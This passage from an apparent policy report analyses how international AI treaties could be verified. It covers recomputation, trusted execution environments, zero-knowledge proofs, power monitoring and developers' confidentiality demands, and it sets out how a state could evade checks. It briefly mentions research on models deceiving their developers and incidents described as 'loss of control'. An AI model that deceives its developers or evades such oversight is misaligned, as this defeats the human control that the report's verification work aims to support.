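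Cankaya wants exact reruns instead. The developer would record the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips and the number of items in each batch. Some of these details are trade secrets, but they would stay inside the developer's site with the rest of the evidence. Cankaya has demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but only for running the model, not training it, and the software is not yet efficient.

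Hardware faults and software errors would still cause some false alarms. Cankaya's system would also check how people use finished models, screening millions of tasks a day. If one in 10,000 checks of honest work failed by accident, a million checks a day would produce 100 false alarms. Treating every alarm as a violation would soon destroy the treaty, but dismissing them all would let a cheat pass off real violations as accidents.

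False alarms also threaten secrecy, because someone has to look more closely at the evidence to explain a failed check. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree in advance on increasing levels of disclosure, ending in a finding of either technical error or malice. Before accepting such a procedure, a developer would want to know how often honest developers fail the checks.

### Whose computers do the checking

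The facility would hold the developer's most valuable files, and its findings would matter to both governments, so each side would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the hardware. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order".

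Cankaya proposes a design in which no processor has to be trusted by both sides. The developer's side, the verifier's side and a third party would each supply a small cluster built from different components. All three clusters would receive the same files at the developer's site and run the same check. Nothing would leave unless their results agreed. The only parts both sides would need to trust are simple ones they could examine under a microscope, such as glass-fibre splitters that copy a signal and devices that let it travel in one direction.

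*Fingerprinting AI Cluster I/O Without Trusted Processors* (2026) applies the same principle to network taps, where processors check each other's hashes so that no single processor has to be trusted. Neither proposal removes every risk. The verifier's cluster would work directly on the developer's weights, so even a tiny leak could matter. The cluster could also send one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, because everyone would notice the disagreement. The parties would have to limit the number of such faults.

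The cost is uncertain too. Cankaya aims for less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, but these are targets in a working draft, not measurements. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives some support to the physical side of the plan, concluding that proven technology is already good enough to build data centres that protect AI models from the most advanced state attackers. But those centres would run finished models with fixed software and limited connections, whereas a treaty facility would have to rerun many developers' training code and admit a rival state's equipment.

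### Trusted execution environments

Another method relies on a sealed-off part of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* explains how outsiders can check one. Attestation shows that a chip is genuine and has the latest security updates. Confidential computing builds on this to create the sealed area and show which code is running there. A developer and a verifier could agree on a checking program, confirm that the chip was running that program and no other, and see only its answer.

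*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a working demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. All the participants could inspect the code before running it on private data from more than one organisation, and none had to reveal data to the others. This also protects the verifier, because a test of whether a model knows how to make biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that saw the questions could train its model to pass.

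Harack thinks that developers and oversight bodies could use this approach at scale today, but gives no figures for its speed, cost or error rate. Recent Nvidia chips already support confidential computing, so it should be cheaper to introduce than a new facility, although a treaty might require replacing older chips. Harack considers it probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

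Both sides would also have to trust the company that made the chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* reports that Lucid Computing, a start-up, is developing software that runs inside these environments and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a chip is training a model. The same article describes Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology. In 2025 China rebuked Nvidia after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. China might therefore distrust an answer signed by an American chip, even if the United States accepted it.

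### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince a verifier that a secret record satisfies a condition without revealing anything else about it. The developer expresses each arithmetic step of a computation as an equation, then produces a proof that it knows weights satisfying all the equations. If the computation were wrong, at least one equation would fail, and the proof would almost certainly fail the verifier's test. The verifier can run this test on its own computer without access to the weights. Both sides need to trust the mathematics and the software, but neither needs to trust the other's chips.

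The main obstacle is how long the proofs take to produce. According to Cankaya, a system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The chip could probably run the model on those tokens in under half a second, so the proof took almost 2,000 times as long. At that ratio, proving an entire 145-day training run on the cluster that did the training would take about 750 years.

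Sampling makes the method much more practical, since one A100 could prove 300 randomly chosen passes in less than three days. Cankaya also reports that proving time grows more slowly than model size. If that trend continued, a model 100 times larger would take only about 10 times as long. But these figures are for running a model, and training involves further calculations. The proofs also use whole numbers, so they do not directly reproduce the rounding in an ordinary training run.

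The usual proofs hide the weights but reveal the architecture, because the equations depend on the number and size of the model's layers. A developer that keeps its architecture secret would have to disclose it to use these proofs. Researchers have produced proofs that hide the architecture of image-recognition networks and reveal only their approximate scale. Doing the same efficiently for large language models remains an open problem.

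### Reading power use and network traffic

A verifier can also try to infer what chips are doing from outside measurements, without seeing the weights, code or data. This is called workload classification. Large training runs require chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest using this difference by physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could communicate freely with one another but have only enough outside bandwidth to send and receive text. They think this would require physical access to the site and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the code.

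Measurements alone are less reliable. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI model used readings of power, temperature, memory and similar signals to distinguish training from ordinary use and to classify a model's size, but gives no accuracy figures. MIRI's *Summary* of the report by Scher and Thiergart says verifiers would do better if they could first examine sample workloads at the site. It also warns that indirect methods are hard to protect against a state trying to deceive verifiers.

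Small errors in predicting a site's power use matter. If a site has 100,000 chips and the verifier can predict its power use from its declared work to within 5%, the unexplained power could supply 5,000 chips, which could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that the verifier can reduce this kind of uncertainty by rerunning declared work on its own hardware and measuring the energy used. The study repeated its measurements on three more A100 chips of the same model, which is the easiest case, since a real data centre may contain several kinds of chip.

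The sensors are fairly cheap, but they give the verifier a continuous record of activity rather than a simple pass or fail result. A rival could infer a developer's timetable from that record unless a sealed system analysed the readings.

| Method | What the verifier learns | What both sides must trust | Main cost | State of development, 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Pass or fail | The secured facility, or their own cluster inside it | Storing snapshots and repeating work | Small demonstrations, but no shared facility |
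| Trusted execution environment | The answer from an agreed program | The chip's maker and its security | Replacing chips that lack the feature | In commercial use, but not proven against leading states |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Pass or fail, and usually the architecture | The mathematics and software | Far more computation than the original work | Laboratory systems for fairly small models |
| Workload classification | Patterns of activity, unless a sealed system analyses them | The sensors and their installation | Installing and guarding sensors | Early tests, with weak results against deception |

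### Chips outside the system

All these methods check computers that the verifier already knows about. A state could provide perfect proofs for every declared chip and train a forbidden model somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track chips from the factory, which they consider more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, but a treaty would also have to account for chips already sold. Inspectors would count the chips at each site and use cameras to check that they stayed there.

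Baker and colleagues propose combining several kinds of evidence. They identify six "layers" of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network taps that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs, combined with reruns of declared work
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence gathering

Each of the six layers, if complete, is supposed to detect violations on its own. If each had a 50% chance of missing a violation, independently of the others, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. The real figure would probably be higher, because some weaknesses affect several layers. For example, a government that could frighten or closely control its engineers would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

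Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. States could introduce the other three layers sooner, but these offer less control over secrets. An engineer who answers an inspector's question may say more than yes or no, so Baker and colleagues want whistleblower reports to stay private and cover only a narrow range of subjects.

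### Rules that require judgement

A computer can check whether a training run stayed below 10²⁶ FLOP or whether a developer is using an approved model. But judging whether a model gives dangerous help to someone making a biological weapon may require an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of a buyer who wants to know that an AI-designed drug has the claimed properties, which only a laboratory test can show. The paper cites earlier work that found limits on how efficiently anyone can verify computations that depend on such outside answers, even when the computations involve no secrets.

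One option is to put an AI auditor inside the secured facility. Cankaya describes a system called Agentic Witnessing, in which the auditor reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". This limits what the auditor can reveal, but the quality of its answers depends on its judgement, and it has to resist attempts to mislead it. When the answer is "unsure", the two governments must decide whether to accept the uncertainty or ask for more information.

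The tests may also be inadequate. MIRI says that AI capabilities in 2026 are still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Baker and colleagues write that even a perfectly verified limit might not reduce the danger that led governments to adopt it. A developer could therefore reveal very little and pass every check while its model remained dangerous.

### Letting the developer check the verifier

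A pass-or-fail system protects a developer only if it reveals nothing beyond the result. Daley proposes a requirement called "filterability", which would separate evidence of compliance from all other information and let the inspected party check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they do not need would not be enough.

Cankaya's design would meet part of this requirement. Fibre splitters would give the developer a copy of every signal leaving the verifier's devices, and the developer could compute the same hashes to confirm that the signal contained only those hashes. The developer's equipment would then convert each signal and send it on, removing any information hidden in the light or its timing. The developer would have less control over the results once they reached the verifier's files.

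Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if the verifier chooses the questions freely. For example, it could repeatedly ask whether a training run used more compute than the midpoint of the remaining range. Each answer would halve that range, so 10 answers would narrow it about a thousandfold. A treaty could prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a commercial system with similar limits, OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which reviews users' confidential data automatically and discloses only predefined safety signals. According to the paper, even controlled outputs may reveal more than intended.

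Daley wants independent tests of what a verifier could learn by asking repeated questions and combining the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but these cover far less than a whole treaty system would. Governments would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept, as they did in the 1963 test-ban talks.

### If a treaty comes before the tools

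The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* outlines one possible scheme, which would install narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and create a mutually verified data centre for private computations. Harack, who worked on the report, expects a robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The field is still small, and Cankaya reports in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Amodo, a company that makes recomputation tools, asks governments and AI developers in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

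Governments might not wait for this work to finish. Scher and Thiergart argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. That would make an early treaty easier to verify, but inspectors would see more of what developers want to hide. Developers that expect a treaty therefore have a commercial reason to pay for these tools now and try them in their own data centres, even if they would prefer no treaty.

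## The protections developers would ask for

No frontier developer appears to have said publicly what protections it would want for declarations under an AI treaty. But in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with outside evaluators over many of the same secrets, and some of the terms are public. These terms show what the companies fear from evaluators they have invited and can dismiss. We can only infer what they would ask of inspectors with a legal right to be there, partly from these terms and partly from what chemical and nuclear firms wanted.

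### What developers have said

The closest thing to a position on declarations is a comment to the US government in which Anthropic (2023) proposed a confidential registry of large training runs. Before training began, a developer would tell its home government about the model's specifications, the computing infrastructure, the intended completion date and its safety plans. Anthropic wanted the highest available protection for the combined registry, but left open who should receive reports and under what secrecy rules. It is unclear from the proposal whether the company would let its government pass the details to a foreign one.

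In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Later that month both companies signed the White House accord. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the accord, which includes independent audits.

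The talks that followed were largely about secrecy. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. They worried that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.

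The agreements that emerged give evaluators more freedom than that, though they still protect a good deal of proprietary information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, set out its terms with OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

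| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees, with internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| Equipment | Company hardware and office space | On-site devices that OpenAI supplies |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Whatever OpenAI declines to provide |
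| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay unpublished |
| Evaluator's answer to a restriction | Can question a redaction in public without revealing the content | Can publish which requests OpenAI declined, and gives the full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The companies disagree about what is most secret. Anthropic withholds its architecture even from METR, which has the widest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. OpenAI says that assessors may receive source code, training data and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) where an evaluation needs them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Negotiators could therefore get different answers from the industry's two best-known companies about which items to protect.

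Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish commercially sensitive information about compute or training, so evaluators see more of it and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions. A treaty secretariat could do the same for other governments. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and none of those evaluators works for a rival state. Developers would presumably want at least as much protection from a treaty inspector as they have with evaluators.

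### Eleven likely demands

| Demand | Precedent | Danger it addresses | Cost to verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer figures, in wider ranges | Chemical production ranges | Leak to a rival firm | Discrepancies become harder to see |
| Secret documents read only on site | Nuclear design information | Theft from the secretariat | Slower comparison with new evidence |
| National authority as filter | Chemical and nuclear declarations | Direct contact with rival states | A state can shield its own firms |
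| Right to refuse inspectors | Chemical and nuclear inspections | Leak to a rival firm or state | Fewer qualified inspectors |
| Limits on inspectors' later jobs | The five-year ban some analysts proposed for chemical inspectors | Leak to a rival firm | Harder recruitment |
| Security standards for the secretariat | The OPCW's classification rules | Espionage | A later start and slower analysis |
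| No use in antitrust, copyright or export-control cases | Germany's rule on chemical data | Use for another purpose | Little, and declarations may become more complete |
| Disclosure exemption | The American law of 1998 | Public release | Fewer outsiders able to spot a false figure |
| Compensation | The same law | Loss after a leak | Governments may narrow access to limit what they owe |
| Suspension of reporting after a breach | No close precedent in either treaty system | Repeated leaks | A period in which a cheat can train unseen |
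| Equal duties on rivals | The chemical treaty's common rules | Competitive disadvantage | More sites to inspect, but fewer places to hide |

### Limits on what leaves the company

Declaring compute as a range is the easiest protection for a developer to adopt, but it is among the most damaging to a secretariat's ability to check declarations. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, which can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year, and declares one run in the band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. If the run used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the declaration leaves room for an undeclared run of 8 × 10²⁶. The secretariat therefore needs the exact figure. Other governments need it less, and a developer might well accept giving the exact figure in one file if all the copies sent abroad gave only ranges.

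Chemical manufacturers kept pressing for such limits after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the treaty's second review conference, the International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) asked that verification cover only the chemicals, activities and information described in the convention. It also said that the risk of revealing other information had grown since the negotiations. Modern plants run from a central control room whose screens show times, temperatures and pressures together, so an inspector who needs one reading may see the whole process.

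An AI laboratory's training dashboard would have the same drawback, since someone checking a start date could also see how fast the model was improving. As a partial answer, the chemical paper suggests letting firms offer documents prepared for quality certification in place of confidential ones. A developer could likewise offer an electricity bill or a cloud invoice to confirm a date. These records would help support the date, but they would not show what the chips were doing.

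Under the evaluator agreements, evaluators already read secrets on the company's premises, using its devices. This is convenient for invited evaluators but awkward for inspectors, because a developer that supplies the laptop can log every file an inspector opens. A developer that is cheating could use the log to learn which violation the secretariat suspects. The secretariat would probably insist on its own machine, sealed at the site between visits.

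Under Anthropic's 2023 proposal, developers would give their plans to their home government. This fits the demand for a national filter, which would keep foreign officials from dealing directly with developers. But a government could pass on a false figure to help its national champion, so inspectors would need the right to put follow-up questions to the company itself, even if a national official were present.

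### Limits on who may look

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Under a treaty, the same power would shrink an already small pool of inspectors. A secretariat might have 12 inspectors who can read training code: five Americans, four Chinese and three from other countries. The United States and China might each refuse the other's citizens and distrust reports on the other country written by its own nationals, leaving only three people to do the work in both countries. Limiting the number of refusals would help, provided a state could still exclude someone for a specific conflict of interest.

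Restrictions on later employment have the same effect. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "cool off periods" and conflict disclosures among its protocols. Inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* A two-year ban from a job paying $500,000 a year would cost an engineer $1 million, or nearly eight years' pay for the best-paid inspector, minus whatever the engineer earned elsewhere.

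The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years' service, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. An AI secretariat that copied the limit and added a post-employment ban would force its experts out and then stop them from practising their profession. Paying former inspectors during the ban would cost less than losing them or suffering a leak. A narrower rule might often be enough, such as one that barred inspectors only from working for competitors of the companies they had visited.

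Security standards for the secretariat are easier to justify. METR disclosed in August 2026 that it had suffered two notable security incidents that year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, they systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. A treaty secretariat would be a more attractive target, and developers might reasonably refuse to file until outside experts had tested its defences. They could also keep objecting that the defences were inadequate, so the treaty would need a fixed standard and a date by which filing must begin.

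### Limits on use and remedies after a leak

A ban on using declarations in other legal cases would address what developers may fear most from their own governments. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". Whatever the source of that count, a company facing such a suit has a reason to describe its next incident as briefly as possible.

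The secretariat would lose little by accepting this demand, and the declarations may even improve. A Chinese company with smuggled chips would be more likely to list them if American export-control officials could not act on the list, although the Chinese government would have to believe that promise. But the demand would harm other people. If a copyright court could not use anything that appeared in a declaration, a developer could shield an embarrassing dataset by declaring it. A better rule would keep the declaration out of court but let authors and regulators obtain the same facts through their ordinary legal powers.

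A disclosure exemption also does little to hinder inspectors directly. Compensation is more complicated, because a single training method could be worth billions of dollars. A finance ministry that had to pay for leaks would probably side with developers when diplomats discussed how much inspectors should see. A capped international fund paid for by all members would weaken that incentive, though it might not cover the full loss.

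The right to stop reporting after a breach would do the most harm to verification. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on its nuclear sites, and the agency could no longer account for Iran's enriched uranium. In AI, even a shorter suspension could matter. In 90 days, the company with 100,000 chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, three times the American reporting threshold of 2023. A cheating state could also leak a file from one of its own companies to create an excuse for suspending reports. Developers could get most of what they want by withholding only the contents of their records during a suspension while still sending hashes, so that inspectors could check the records later.

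Unlike the other demands, the demand for equal duties would mean more verification. The ICCA paper called for controls "on a universal basis" to avoid an uneven burden and distorted competition. American AI developers would have the same complaint about any treaty that left out China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China is not among them, and its foreign ministry objected to closed groupings. Such a group could protect its members' secrets quite well, but a reporting duty limited to it would burden only one side of the rivalry between the United States and China.

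### Leading, smaller and open-weight developers

Developers would prioritize these demands differently. The leading firms have the most to lose from a leaked training method and can most easily pay for an isolated inspection room. They may prefer strict security rules for everyone, since competitors with fewer staff would find them harder to meet.

A smaller company would care first about the threshold for declarations, because below it the company would report nothing and keep its secrets whatever else the treaty required. Above the threshold, secrecy would matter more to it than to a large firm, as the ICCA paper says of chemical companies with few products. But it might also gain if declarations were published, because it could learn how much compute the leading companies needed for a given result.

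Developers of open-weight models would still want to protect their plans before release and their data and methods afterwards. Noahpinion notes that companies publicly disclose very little about how they develop AI, whether their models are open or closed. An open-weight developer could ask inspectors for lighter treatment because anyone can test its finished model without entering the company. But those tests would not reveal whether the developer had also trained a larger model it did not release.

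### The case for less secrecy

Critics of the evaluator agreements have already made most of the arguments that opponents of secrecy in a treaty would make. They mainly argue that the information a company considers crucial intellectual property can be the same information that shows whether its model is dangerous. The Indian Express reports that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions in past dealings with the laboratories.

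The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of the effect. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually provided. They also said that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would face less of this pressure, though a secretariat still depends on its members for money and cooperation.

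Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees some assessors interview. Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that assessors can ask to meet people not on the approved list.

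Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, also cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. In the same essay, three safety researchers call the new terms a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI had recently dismissed them, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration. They have a personal quarrel with the company, but their dismissals could still discourage other employees from speaking freely. Treaty interviews would be nearly worthless if the company chose the witnesses and could then dismiss them.

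Secrecy can also protect the companies that are already ahead. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters in a story carried by The Indian Express that without standards, control over access gives laboratories leverage over what evaluators report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture is both Anthropic's first embedded evaluator and its business partner, although a group of evaluators has argued against such combinations. A secretariat funded by governments would avoid that conflict of interest.

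The post on Noahpinion goes further and argues that the public interest in how far companies have automated their own research outweighs commercial sensitivity. But it would legally require companies to publish only information about risk management, not technical information about AI progress, and it accepts that some sensitive information should go only to the US government. Its position is closer to the developers' than its argument suggests, because both would keep recent breakthroughs secret and they differ mainly over older and more general figures.

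Other states have a stronger objection, which is that a government that receives only the secretariat's verdict cannot tell whether the inspectors saw enough to reach it. Evaluators have negotiated a partial remedy, the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of their work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". Under a treaty, the secretariat could tell every member which kinds of evidence a host had withheld and whether this weakened the secretariat's finding. That would reveal little commercial information and would make excessive secrecy visible.

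American negotiators warned in 2001 that competitors could present such restrictions as a sign of guilt. If the secretariat published the same standard list for every inspected company, any one restriction would look less unusual.

### Confidentiality in AI treaty proposals

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, particularly in how it involves industry. They base their case on a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. Treaties between two states used inspectors from the other side 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4% of cases. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often. They would therefore put continuous monitoring first, using power-grid data, records of chip exports, patterns in cloud services and readings that companies volunteer. Inspectors would follow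 up anomalies, respond to members' requests and routinely visit the largest sites.

The proposed continuous feed would treat trade secrets very differently from the OPCW's system. A chemical plant files a few forms a year, each with a classification that its government has chosen. A continuous feed gives officials no natural point at which to read and classify the data, and it would show a competitor when a laboratory moved from experiments to a large run. Under the proposal, unexplained compute would also trigger challenge inspections automatically, because governments tend not to accuse a state with a powerful patron. That would help smaller members, but a false alarm could bring inspectors into a laboratory without any government deciding that the intrusion was worthwhile.

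The outline contains no confidentiality clause and leaves staffing, the triggers and the terms of access for later work. Anthropic's registry offers stronger secrecy, but only the home government receives the information. A French-led statement of November 2026 avoids the problem. It promises a public repository of "non-sensitive" information about risk assessments, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Canadian developer Cohere and several governments endorsed it, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The statement is not binding, and non-sensitive information would rarely reveal a forbidden training run.

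A treaty that required sensitive information could follow the chemical rule, under which members see one another's declarations, or the nuclear rule, under which the agency keeps them to itself. It could also apply each rule to different parts of the same declaration.

### One declaration in three tiers

For example, a developer plans a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 chips, starting on 1 March and lasting 145 days. The site has 120,000 chips, and the developer says the other 20,000 will serve customers. The table groups the information by who needs it.

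| Tier | Contents |
|---|---|
| All states parties | The number of declared runs in each country, the compute band of each run, the national total of chips, the result of each check and any limits on the inspectors' access |
| Secretariat only | The developer's name, exact compute, start date and duration, the chips at each site, monthly chip-hours and hashes of the training records |
| Never leaves the site | Weights, architecture, code, training data, detailed logs and the full results of evaluations |

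Other governments would learn that the country has declared one run of between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP. From this they could roughly estimate the model's size, but not when the run would finish. The date the notice arrived would still be a clue to the run's timing, so the developer would want the secretariat to send notices in batches, perhaps twice a year. A 145-day run could then begin and end between two batches, and other governments would lose their early warning unless the secretariat had to alert them at once to any run that exceeded the treaty's limit.

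The secretariat calculates how much computing the declared run leaves unaccounted for. Over 145 days, 120,000 chips provide about 418 million chip-hours. The declared run uses 348 million, and the remaining 70 million could support a second run of about 10²⁶ FLOP. No other government could do this calculation from the band, so they would all depend on the secretariat to do it properly. Inspectors would check a random sample of the records for the other 20,000 chips on site, preferably by a method that released only a pass or fail result.

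If the developer refused to show those records because they contained customers' data, the secretariat would report the restriction to all members. It might then accept other evidence, such as measurements showing that the 20,000 chips could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model. If the question were still unresolved after a fixed period, say 30 days, the exact figures would go to the treaty's governing council. Developers would probably resist this exception more than any other part of the scheme, but without it, a state could use the tiers to keep evidence of a violation from the governments able to act on it.

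Some items could move between tiers as they lost value. The secretariat could release the exact compute total to all members a year after the run ended, by which time competitors would usually have matched the model. An open-weight developer's architecture and weights would become public on release, so only its data, code and logs would stay on site.

A treaty between only the United States and China would need to divide the information differently. For each country, "all states parties" would mean its main rival, and many of the secretariat's staff might be that rival's citizens. Developers in both countries would have good reason to keep the exact compute and dates on site as well, and to send only the band and the result of the check across the border. Negotiators could accept that only if the checking equipment were reliable enough to replace the secretariat's own calculations.
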